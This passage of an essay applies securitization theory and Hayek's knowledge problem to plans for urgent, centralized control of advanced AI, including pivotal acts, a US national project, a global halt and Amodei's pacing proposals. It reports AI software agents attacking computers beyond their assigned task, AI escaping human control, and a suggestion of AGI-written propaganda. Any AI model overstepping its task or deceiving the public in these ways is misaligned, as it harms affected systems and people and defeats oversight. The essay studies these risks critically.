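# Securitization and emergency powers as an objection to urgent, centralized plans for advanced AI

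## The dispute and its terms

Some researchers and policy writers hold that advanced artificial intelligence could, within years, kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its future. Several of them conclude from this that a small number of actors, perhaps two governments or one laboratory backed by a state, should plan how the world will get through the arrival of such systems and then carry out the plan. Such a plan, a designed endgame, sets in advance both the arrangement and who runs it.

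Designed endgames have drawn two sorts of criticism. Economists and historians of state planning doubt that anyone knows enough to design one. Scholars of security politics and emergency powers worry about what happens to authority once people accept that survival is at stake, especially whether those who take emergency powers ever give them back.

Critics first object that planners lack the knowledge their plan requires. Planners reply that the danger is too close and too final for anyone to learn by trial and error. Critics then raise their second objection, that "there is no time" is itself an emergency claim and listeners should judge it as they would any other.

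### The knowledge problem

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, made the classic version of the first objection, against the central planning of economies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that if one mind held all the facts about what people want and what means exist, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic, and economists could state the conditions mathematically. But those facts are scattered among millions of people, in bits that are incomplete and often contradictory. A shipper, for instance, knows which freighter is about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot fully convey such knowledge, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The facts also change while a central board is still compiling them. Hayek concluded that decisions should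 lie with the people who know the local circumstances, and that they can learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy from prices. Later writers named this the knowledge problem and applied it well beyond socialism. Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021), a post on an economics blog, challenges advocates of industrial policy, and even of a few protective tariffs, to explain how the authority will acquire the knowledge it needs.

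James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale, reached a similar conclusion from history. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he asked why large schemes to improve human life had so often gone badly, with Soviet collectivization, forced villagization in Tanzania and the building of Brasília among his cases. In his account, officials first make a society legible by simplifying it into maps, registers and standard units so that they can steer it from an office. Some of them also hold what Scott called high modernism, a great confidence that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines. He thought this combination became disastrous when a state was willing to force its design through and civil society was too weak to resist, and he added that emergencies encourage such schemes. The schemes lose *metis*, his word for practical know-how that people build up over years in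 one place and can never fully write down. Scott illustrated the problem with German foresters who replaced mixed woods with rows of a single species, which were easy to count and yielded well for one generation of trees. The second generation did poorly because the foresters had cleared away undergrowth and soil life that nobody had thought to count. Scott did not share Hayek's trust in markets. He held that large corporations simplify the world in much the same way, which matters for advanced AI because a few companies build it.

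Applied to AI, the objection is that the designer of an endgame would need to know when dangerous capabilities will appear, which safety methods will work, how excluded governments and firms will react, and what people living under the arrangement will want a generation later. These require different kinds of knowledge. Hayek accepted that a group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose the experts, but he thought scientific knowledge was only a small part of what society relies on. Whether a training method produces a controllable system looks like a question for experts, but how China would respond to an American monopoly on advanced AI, or the United States to a Chinese one, does not. The objection is therefore strongest against the political half of a designed endgame. It is weaker against a simple prohibition, which needs a workable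 definition of the forbidden activity but not a plan for everything that follows.

The objection is also incomplete, because even if planners know too little, it does not follow that dispersed decisions would go better. Hayek's alternative to planning was the price system, but no market price makes a laboratory pay for a risk of extinction that it imposes on everyone else.

### "No time for trial and error"

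The planners reply that Hayek's and Scott's alternatives work only if someone survives the failures. Both men trusted processes that improve through failure. A firm that misjudges demand closes, and its competitors take note; Scott advised officials to take small steps and to prefer ones they could undo. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2002 paper that trial and error cannot be used for existential risks, because there would be no later chance to apply the lesson. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the control of advanced AI, has made the same argument about systems more capable than their makers. He argues that engineers normally get many attempts at a hard problem, but that the first serious failure with such a system would leave no chance to try again.

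In reply, a planner can admit to knowing far too little and still maintain that a crude plan carried out in time is better than a good plan that comes too late. On this view, waiting for better knowledge is also a risk.

But the argument rules out trial and error only if the failure would be both irreversible and near. If it is irreversible but decades away, there is time to experiment with weaker systems and argue about institutions. If it is near but survivable, people can learn from it, though not without harm. The claim that it is near is a forecast, and the people making it are often those whose knowledge the critics have just questioned.

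Critics reply that saying survival is at stake and there is no time is a political act as well as a prediction. If listeners accept the claim, they stop debating whether the planners know enough before they have settled the question, and whoever has a plan ready may proceed. The critics therefore want to ask what people ask about emergency claims in general: who is making the claim, whose agreement it needs, which rules the proposed action would break, and what would end the exception. None of this shows that the planners are wrong, since an emergency claim can have these political effects and still be true.

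### Securitization as the 1998 framework defines it

The vocabulary for this rejoinder comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars named after the city where their peace research institute was based. In *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter, Baele and Thomson trace the idea of securitization to a 1989 working paper by Ole Wæver, a member of the group. Wæver attacked two common assumptions: that threats exist before anyone speaks of them, and that more security is always better. He challenged the first using the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a speech act, an utterance that changes the world instead of describing it, such as "I do" at a wedding. Wæver thought a leader who says "this is a matter of security" does something similar, by claiming a special right to use whatever means are necessary.

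Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned this into a full framework in *Security* (1998). Securitization, in their sense, is the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that warrants measures outside normal politics. It has these parts:

- Securitizing actor: the person or body that declares something to be under threat. Usually this is someone in authority, such as a minister or a government, though lobbyists and pressure groups can play the part.
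- Referent object: the thing whose survival the actor says is at stake, and which has a legitimate claim to survive. Often it is the state. It can also be a nation, an economy, an ecosystem or humanity.
- Existential threat: the development that the actor presents as endangering the referent object's survival. A threat to its comfort or prosperity falls short.
- Audience: those whose acceptance the exceptional measures require. Depending on the case this may be the public, a parliament, or a circle of officials or officers.
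- Extraordinary measures: actions that break the rules or procedures that would normally bind those who take them.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place issues on a scale. At the bottom are non-politicized issues, which the state does not deal with and people hardly argue about in public. A politicized issue has entered public policy, so governments must decide on it and spend money on it, under the usual procedures and in the face of the usual opposition. A securitized issue is handled outside those procedures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer from a site for critical legal scholars, quotes the 1998 definition of securitization as the move that takes politics "beyond the established rules of the game." Desecuritization moves an issue back down the scale, from emergency treatment to ordinary political bargaining, and the Copenhagen authors generally preferred it.

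In the 1998 framework, a speech claiming that something threatens survival and needs exceptional action is only a securitizing move. It becomes securitization if the audience accepts it, and Baele and Thomson specify that the audience has to accept both the description of the threat and the measures. Much confusion comes from treating every alarmed speech as a securitization. Moves are more likely to succeed when the speaker has standing and the moment is favorable. In a 1995 chapter, Wæver had written that something is by definition a security problem when elites declare it to be one, which leaves the audience little role. The later version is more useful for AI, because many people with some standing have declared an existential threat and governments have mostly gone on treating the subject as ordinary policy.

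The theory describes how threats gain political standing, not how dangerous they are. According to E-International Relations, an issue becomes a security issue because an actor has defined it as a threat to survival, and the objective facts do not settle the matter. Critical Legal Thinking gives the stock example that far more people die each year in traffic accidents than in terrorist attacks, yet governments have securitized terrorism, with mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights among the results. A lethal danger can also go for years without anyone in power treating it as one. A skeptic can therefore show that AI companies or politicians are securitizing AI without showing that AI is safe. A planner who proves that AI is lethal still has to justify any particular exception to the rules.

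The Copenhagen authors were critical of securitization, which they thought narrows the room for political contest, and most of their successors have regarded it as damaging to democracy. Others disagree, and Critical Legal Thinking notes the argument that governments should securitize the climate crisis because it is so grave. Either judgment needs reasons from outside the descriptive theory.

### A worked example: Senator Sanders's speech

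On 2 December 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said on the US Senate floor that "AI is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress."

Sanders had been pushing the issue up the scale for more than a year before he used the word "emergency". In an earlier op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he complained that AI was getting far too little discussion in Congress, in the media and among the public, which suggests he found the issue insufficiently politicized. On 25 February he told the Senate that it stood at the start of the most profound technological revolution in history (Congressional Record, 2026). By September he was proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, and a pause on advanced AI. No prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before,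 according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

As a securitizing actor, Sanders has a national following and a Senate seat but no technical authority. He acknowledged this, telling his colleagues to listen to experts rather than to him. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* lists several of the people he then cited, including Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field. Sanders attributed to Hinton an estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will lead to human extinction within a few decades. He also quoted the heads of AI companies. Relying on others' authority fits the theory, because a speaker's legitimacy is one of the conditions under which a securitizing move succeeds. Sanders also had a political interest. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, describes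 the speech as part of a playbook for an issue that presidential candidates will have to face in 2028.

In his speech, Sanders warned that AI threatens jobs, privacy, children's emotional well-being and democracy. Any of these threats could support an ordinary bill, but his greatest fear was that AI that becomes smarter than people could escape human control. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes him on the danger to "the very future existence of the human race." The referent object of the existential claim was therefore humanity, while the phrase "national emergency" pointed to the United States. He linked the two by citing recent outages in air travel, banking and email, which he suggested might be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns in essential services. The administration said the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks, according to *Bernie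 Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), and President Trump said he was not worried about them.

Sanders sought acceptance from Congress and cited public opinion as support. He cited polls in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their communities and 81 percent thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI, and he pointed out that 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centers had passed. These figures are weaker support than they look, since a person can oppose a data center because of electricity bills or water use without thinking about extinction. A Politico poll that Giella cites is more relevant. It found that about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That result shows agreement about the threat, but it doesn't show which remedy people would accept.

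Those with the power to act disagreed well before the speech. In September, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that the Republican Senate majority leader found guardrails for the most advanced models sensible, while the president saw no role for Congress. The president's view matters more than most because only he can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) notes that a senator's declaration changes no law. No vote followed the speech. The bill Sanders wants, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, though he plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

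Of the components of securitization, extraordinary measures fit Sanders's case worst. He asked for a pause, a ban and a moratorium on data centers, which would be drastic interventions in an industry. But he asked Congress to enact them by statute, after debate and a vote, and a legislature breaks none of the rules that bind it by passing a law. His language was a securitizing move because it described an outright threat to survival, but he was requesting ordinary lawmaking. As of early December the move had not succeeded as a securitization, and it is doubtful that the word would apply even if Congress passed the bill under its normal procedures.

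The speech also differs from a designed endgame in who would make the decision. Sanders complained that a few very rich men already decide. He said critics who call him an alarmist are asking the public to rely on the honesty of the billionaires who own the AI companies. He used the emergency claim to argue for moving authority from a handful of executives to an elected assembly. Someone who objects to emergency talk because it concentrates power would have to address the power those executives already hold.

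He gave a layman's version of the planners' reply about the risk itself. He allowed that his critics might be right that AI would turn out well without safeguards, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry."

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, publicly rejected the claim and objected to that sentence among others. Cato grants that Sanders invoked no legal power but argues that the framing could still do harm by discouraging more careful discussion of policy. It also makes a recognizably Hayekian argument that requiring innovators to seek government approval would limit them to trying what officials can imagine, and would prevent the best outcomes along with the worst. Cato disputes the facts as well, pointing to AI's uses in disaster response and workplace safety, and to earlier alarms that came to little, such as the Y2K computer bug and the fears in 2019 about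 the release of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Y2K is an awkward example, because organizations spent years repairing their date code before the deadline. A record of false alarms is a reason to trust the people raising them less, but it cannot establish how dangerous the systems of 2026 are.

Cato's remaining argument is that if politicians call AI an emergency now, the public may not listen when a real AI emergency arrives, such as a widespread cyberattack. Both sides accept that some AI event would be an emergency, but they disagree about the threshold. The commentary also takes up a proposal from Kevin Frazier, another Cato writer, to discuss how to limit government power in a declared AI emergency before anyone declares one.

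## The case for a planned emergency response to AI

Sanders asked Congress for a law. Other people who share his fear have worked out in more detail who should take charge of AI and with what powers. Their plans differ greatly, but most rest on one line of reasoning, which its holders would put roughly like this:

1. A catastrophe from advanced AI may be irreversible.
2. The catastrophe may come within years.
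3. The companies and countries building AI have strong reasons to continue even if they are afraid of it, because anyone who slows down alone falls behind.
4. Legislatures, courts and treaty talks work too slowly to stop them in time.
5. Someone must therefore design a response now and carry it out, with enough power to make the others comply.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies supported the claim about incentives in a 2026 open letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once.

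In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. Treebeard is a wise, tree-like creature who takes a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. The employees who signed the letter accept most of them, yet they asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, or name anyone to take charge. Supporting a designed endgame also requires believing that a particular plan would do better than whatever would happen without it, and the planners disagree about which plan that is.

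### A world vulnerable to its own inventions

The most general version of the case applies to all technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and gray ones, which do some harm. They can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

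His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
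- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

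The remedy depends on the kind of black ball. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a state would need to catch every would-be bomber in advance. Bostrom calls this preventive policing and imagines what it might take: everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, software flags suspicious behavior, and officers watch the feed and decide whether to intervene. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of global output.

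A different danger arises if a few powerful states can each gain by striking first. Policing citizens does little to prevent that. The remedy is a global authority that can forbid states from using the technology destructively.

Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in the second group. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone less careful. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help with dangers of this kind, and he thinks it could as easily make things worse. So as long as only a few large developers can build the most advanced AI, his argument supports a world authority much more than it supports cameras around people's necks. It would support the cameras too if dangerous AI became cheap enough for anyone to build.

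Bostrom also argues that governments might have to act before the danger is visible. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. In a bad case, a new discovery might be misused within hours or days, while a surveillance system or a treaty takes years to build. One answer is to build the surveillance system early and keep it on standby. Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler could switch the system on, and that a world government in the wrong hands might permanently end political progress. But he argues that starting a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one from being started in a panic.

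His claims are more modest than his examples. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers it as one reason for stronger governance, without judging whether it outweighs the reasons against. But he doesn't require that governance to be legitimate. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would suffice for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency.

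### One decisive act

In 2022 Yudkowsky described a plan for a single laboratory. He thought people could not simply agree not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He estimated that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to. The first would have to use those two years for a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI.

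Yudkowsky's usual example was an AGI that releases microscopic machines to melt the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and prevents anyone from networking new ones. Destroying only the existing chips would not be enough, because rivals would make more. He said he used the example because it was unrealistic, and it stood in for other acts of similar size.

A pivotal act needs no standing bureaucracy and, in principle, no lasting rule over anybody. But a few dozen engineers would decide for the whole world without its consent, and afterwards they would still have the system that carried out the act. In an online discussion of the idea, one participant asked why the nearest government would not immediately arrest the team and seize its AGI. Yudkowsky's side replied that some acts might not provoke governments and suggested propaganda written by an AGI, which might keep the team out of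 prison but would replace force with mass deception.

### A national project

In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States government should handle superintelligence. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman systems, thought no start-up was fit to do so, and compared relying on one to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He considered AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and predicted that the government would have some form of AGI program, which he named the Project, by 2027 or 2028.

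Aschenbrenner expected the leading laboratories and cloud companies to join more or less voluntarily, much as defense contractors work with the Pentagon. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for enormous computing clusters. The purpose was to develop advanced AI well before China, so that there would be time to work on safety, which a lead of only weeks would not allow. Afterwards the United States and its allies would offer other countries a share of the benefits if they limited their own programs.

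Aschenbrenner's essay both forecasts what a frightened government would do and recommends it. The forecast runs to 2028, so it could still prove correct. He preferred a military chain of command, backed by courts and a constitution, to the private judgment of a chief executive. His plan concentrates authority in one state and speeds up the development that other planners want to stop. Critics object that it turns a danger to humanity into a contest between nations.

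### A global halt

Within a few years, Yudkowsky had given up on rescue by a laboratory and was calling for governments to track and restrict GPUs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. They wanted all computing power that could train such a system to be put under international monitoring. As a cautious limit, they suggested making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without monitoring. They would also ban research into more efficient methods, since better methods make any limit on chips obsolete. They thought countries should be ready to destroy a forbidden data center in another country if diplomacy failed to shut it down.

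Researchers at MIRI turned the idea into a draft treaty later that year. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, well below what the leading models of 2023 had used. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and place it where inspectors could monitor it. Existing models could stay in use. The researchers assumed that the two governments would not trust each other, so they devoted much of the treaty to tracking chips and checking what they compute. They conceded that the political will for the treaty did not exist.

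A prohibition avoids much of the knowledge problem, but enforcing it would take great power. Inspectors would need access to every large data center in the world, some scientific research would become illegal, and a state that never signed the agreement could be attacked.

### Pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's software agents had attacked computers at the AI company Hugging Face that were unrelated to their assigned task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines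 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article, this would take a waiver from antitrust law.
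- Democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments. The same article lists four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

The evaluators would report and verify, which is far from emergency rule. The second of the three steps is more concerning, since it would let competitors agree on how fast all of them may develop AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the co-founder's answer to the slowness of law, which is that companies should set standards together while legislation is still on its way.

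In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei moved closer to supporting public authority over AI. He proposed a law that would let the government block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that careful developers can make the risks very small.

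Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model built by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how much time the waiting period would gain. Even if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If developers instead kept throughout to Anthropic's own voluntary version, which lasts 14 days, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. These are medians of very wide distributions from one group's model, and a regulator could lengthen the waiting period. Still, on these figures the most concrete part of the plan gains months at best, whereas its author hoped in the September essay to gain "even an extra year or two". Häggström (2026), in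 *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

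Verification is difficult for any plan that covers more than one country. The New Indian Express objects that the Cold War arms talks Amodei took as a model limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside could tell the difference, but only in companies and countries that let them in.

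### What each plan has to add

Aschenbrenner, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that superintelligence may be only years away, but they disagree about how to respond. Aschenbrenner would use a national lead in AI to work on safety, while Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid the work that produces such a lead. Even if they are right about the timing, at least one of these plans is badly wrong, so each depends on a further claim besides urgency.

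| Plan | Who would be in charge | What must be true besides the shortage of time |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive policing and global governance (Bostrom) | States at home, and a world institution or one dominant superpower above them | Some technologies will spread or tempt states too quickly for any response begun afterwards |
| Pivotal act (Yudkowsky, 2022) | The first team with an AGI | The team can control its AGI well enough for one enormous task, and nobody stops it |
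| The Project (Aschenbrenner) | The US government | China will not stop, and a lead will buy enough safety |
| Global halt (Yudkowsky and Soares; MIRI) | A coalition led by the United States and China | Nobody will soon learn to make superintelligence safe, and rivals can verify a ban |
| Pacing (Amodei) | Companies first, then national regulators | Careful developers can make the risk very small with a modest delay |

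Most of these further claims concern China, verification or the difficulty of making AI safe. Accepting that there is an emergency doesn't settle any of them. Yudkowsky said in 2022 that he thought human science could solve the safety problem, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He despaired because of the deadline, so a great deal depends on how near it is.

### How short is the time?

In January 2026, Amodei also expected the world to face "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He meant machines with the ability of Nobel laureates across many fields. He thought AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years at most if the trend of the past decade continued, though he said this was not certain.

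Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May expected AGI much later. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, said 2047.

Both forecasts have weaknesses. Amodei sees models that outsiders do not, but he also has a financial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Investors would presumably welcome the prediction that AI will soon outdo people at everything, but perhaps not the warning that it might take over the internet. The institute's panel has less at stake, but the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating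 progress.

The two forecasts also describe different events. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly not physical. A system could do enormous damage by computer long before it met that standard, and one that surpassed people at everything might be obedient.

The urgency argument requires only that catastrophe may come within years, so a median forecast of 2050 does not refute it. People insure against fires that are much less likely than early AGI. A moderate chance of early AGI is a good reason to build the tools that the AI employees asked for, since they would be useful whenever the danger came. But it is a poor reason for a national crash program, which would bring the dangerous systems closer if there was more time than its planners had thought. The case for skipping debate this year is also weaker if there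 is only a moderate chance of early AGI, although waiting for certainty could leave too little time to act.

### Who decides if nobody plans?

Critics suspect the planners of wanting the great power their plans would require. The planners' best reply is Sanders's point that a few executives already decide for everyone. Karpf, a critic of the planners, describes the present arrangement as a handful of unrestrained companies racing for market share and investors' money, and calls it a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. Lifland makes the same reply but concedes that he expects contested judgments whenever a government blocks a model, because the science of measuring the risks is so poor. He still thinks that is better than trusting companies to weigh the dangers of their own business.

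The reply supports public authority over the companies, but not every plan provides that. It does not support a laboratory that intends to decide for everyone by itself, or show that the people who run the race should set its speed. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the dangers of racing but concludes that society should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. A plan like the Project could even shift decisions from several chief executives to one government, which might then use AI to make itself impossible to remove.

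Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who takes extinction risk seriously, raised a different objection. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) responds to people who held that the best or only way to reduce that risk was for one team to use a safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, though not necessarily with violence. He thought their arguments were flawed and that the intention itself does harm long before anyone acts on it. If a laboratory plans to disable its competitors one day, they have less reason to cooperate with it now. They may keep their safety research from it or hurry to avoid being shut down, which would worsen the race used to justify the plan.

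In his follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that humanity could change course through many acts by many people and institutions. He admitted that this requires more coordination than one enormous act, but thought it might be more feasible and involve less extreme risk-taking.

Critch had imagined the wider world becoming able to deal with an AGI that had leaked onto the internet, or with a nation developing one irresponsibly. Yudkowsky replied that this was a fairy tale, obviously impossible in real life, and challenged him to start with something vastly simpler, a ban on gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The challenge is fair, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's own later plan for a worldwide halt, which needs far more cooperation than a ban on one kind of biology.

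Other defenders were happy to discuss pivotal processes and objected only to making pivotal acts taboo. They reasoned that if someone may one day have to consider such an act, people should be able to discuss it. Their opponents answered that the phrase "pivotal act" leads people to think about sudden, powerful actions and overlook gradual ones.

Critch's objection applies most strongly to plans that rivals would see as an attack, and much less to a treaty, which they would have to sign. The pacing plan falls somewhere between, because it invites American competitors to coordinate but also aims to keep China behind through chip controls. The New Indian Express reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan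 an attempt to "uphold Washington’s monopolistic hegemony" in technology. President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins."

Critch would predict this pattern, since the companies treated as partners were friendly and the country treated as an opponent was not. But it is only one case, a company gives up little by endorsing a plan, and the *Global Times* might have attacked any American proposal. A formal model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, also supports Critch's view. In one of its scenarios, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when that country comes to think a catastrophe would harm it more than it had assumed, but cutting its supply of chips does not end the sprint.

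Despite the hostile rhetoric, the White House took steps that same month toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this but still insisted on the export controls.

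## The securitization objection

The planners disagree about a great deal, but most of them take the same step from survival to authority. Because everyone might die, they reason, someone should have powers that nobody has in normal times. The securitization objection concerns that step, and it would apply even if the planners were exactly right about the danger. As an argument, it runs roughly like this:

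1. Someone who says that survival is at stake puts preventing the threat above every other value, since people have to be alive to enjoy the rest.
2. If prevention comes first and time is short, the decision moves to whoever can act fastest, and in secret if a rival might be watching.
3. Anyone who objects seems to be delaying the rescue, so those in charge start to treat dissent as part of the danger.
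4. The public has to believe the claim before anyone can check it, because conclusive proof would be the catastrophe itself.
5. People who gain power in this way escape many of the checks that would normally catch their mistakes and abuses.
6. So a grave threat is not enough to justify exceptional power. Whoever asks for it must also show why the power is necessary and why they should be the ones to hold it.

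Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* explains the reasoning behind the first premise. It defines a security problem as something that can undercut a state's political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions." A state that has lost its independence can no longer set its own tax policy, so its leaders can insist on dealing with an invader first. The same reasoning applies to human extinction, which would end every other debate.

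The later steps tend to follow the first, but they don't have to. Sanders called AI a threat to the human race and then asked for a vote. Amodei would let the government block models, though not in secret. Yudkowsky's pivotal act, which a few engineers would carry out on their own judgment, includes nearly all of the steps, and Aschenbrenner's Project includes many of them. The objection is stronger against plans that include more of these steps.

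### Why Wæver wanted "less security"

Wæver developed his preference for desecuritization by studying Cold War Europe. The communist governments of Eastern Europe feared unrest at home and saw almost any contact between their citizens and the West as potentially dangerous. Once a government had called such contact a security matter, it could use any means to stop it, including, as a last resort, its allies' tanks. Wæver likened pressing such a government for fundamental change to playing against an opponent who can rewrite the rules at will. The third premise describes these governments well, because much of the danger they feared was dissent.

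Reformers could gain little by asking for a better kind of security, since the Eastern governments decided what counted as security, but they could try to give those governments fewer occasions to invoke it. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, spoke of stabilizing the status quo to overcome it. If the West removed some of the threats to the Eastern governments, they would have fewer excuses for repression. Talks about human rights then became a way to bargain over how far those governments could restrict contact with the West. Wæver summed up the aim of détente as "less security, more politics!" and described the process as negotiated desecuritization.

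In his account, the communist governments collapsed in 1989 when their own elites lost faith in them and nobody was willing to issue the call to order. He did not claim that détente brought them down, but he thought it had arguably softened the regimes beforehand. That is plausible but hard to establish from one episode.

Wæver also argued that security and insecurity both involve a threat, and differ in whether people feel they have an answer to it. He preferred a third condition, in which nobody thinks about the matter in terms of threat and defense. Few people in France today, for example, would say they feel secure against a German invasion, because the possibility doesn't cross their minds.

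In a later paper with Carsten Bagge Laustsen, which Baele and Thomson quote, Wæver gave two reasons for treating desecuritization as the ideal, other things being equal. Securitization has anti-democratic effects, and it encourages conflict, escalation and security dilemmas, in which one state's defensive preparations frighten another into making its own. The second reason applies to a national AI project meant to outpace China. The qualification "other things being equal" leaves room for cases in which the danger is worse than the harm done by securitizing it.

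Wæver argued against treating the environment as a security issue, but his argument applies only partly to AI. He pointed out that security has traditionally been a contest of wills, whereas nobody intends environmental damage. A rival government building superintelligence fits the traditional picture, while a company that carelessly causes a catastrophe is closer to the environmental case. A system that worked against its own operators would be more like an opponent than like pollution. One of the warnings he cited does apply easily to AI, namely that the word "security" implies that the state should provide the defense. Armies and intelligence agencies can guard a data center, but they have no obvious skill at making the AI system inside it controllable.

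### Who defines an existential risk?

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp apply a version of the objection to the academic study of human extinction. They argue that a small and unrepresentative group has defined what counts as an existential risk and has built its own values into the definition. They call the group's outlook the techno-utopian approach, which combines the hope that humans will become something better through technology, the view that people should maximize total well-being, and the belief that the far future matters overwhelmingly.

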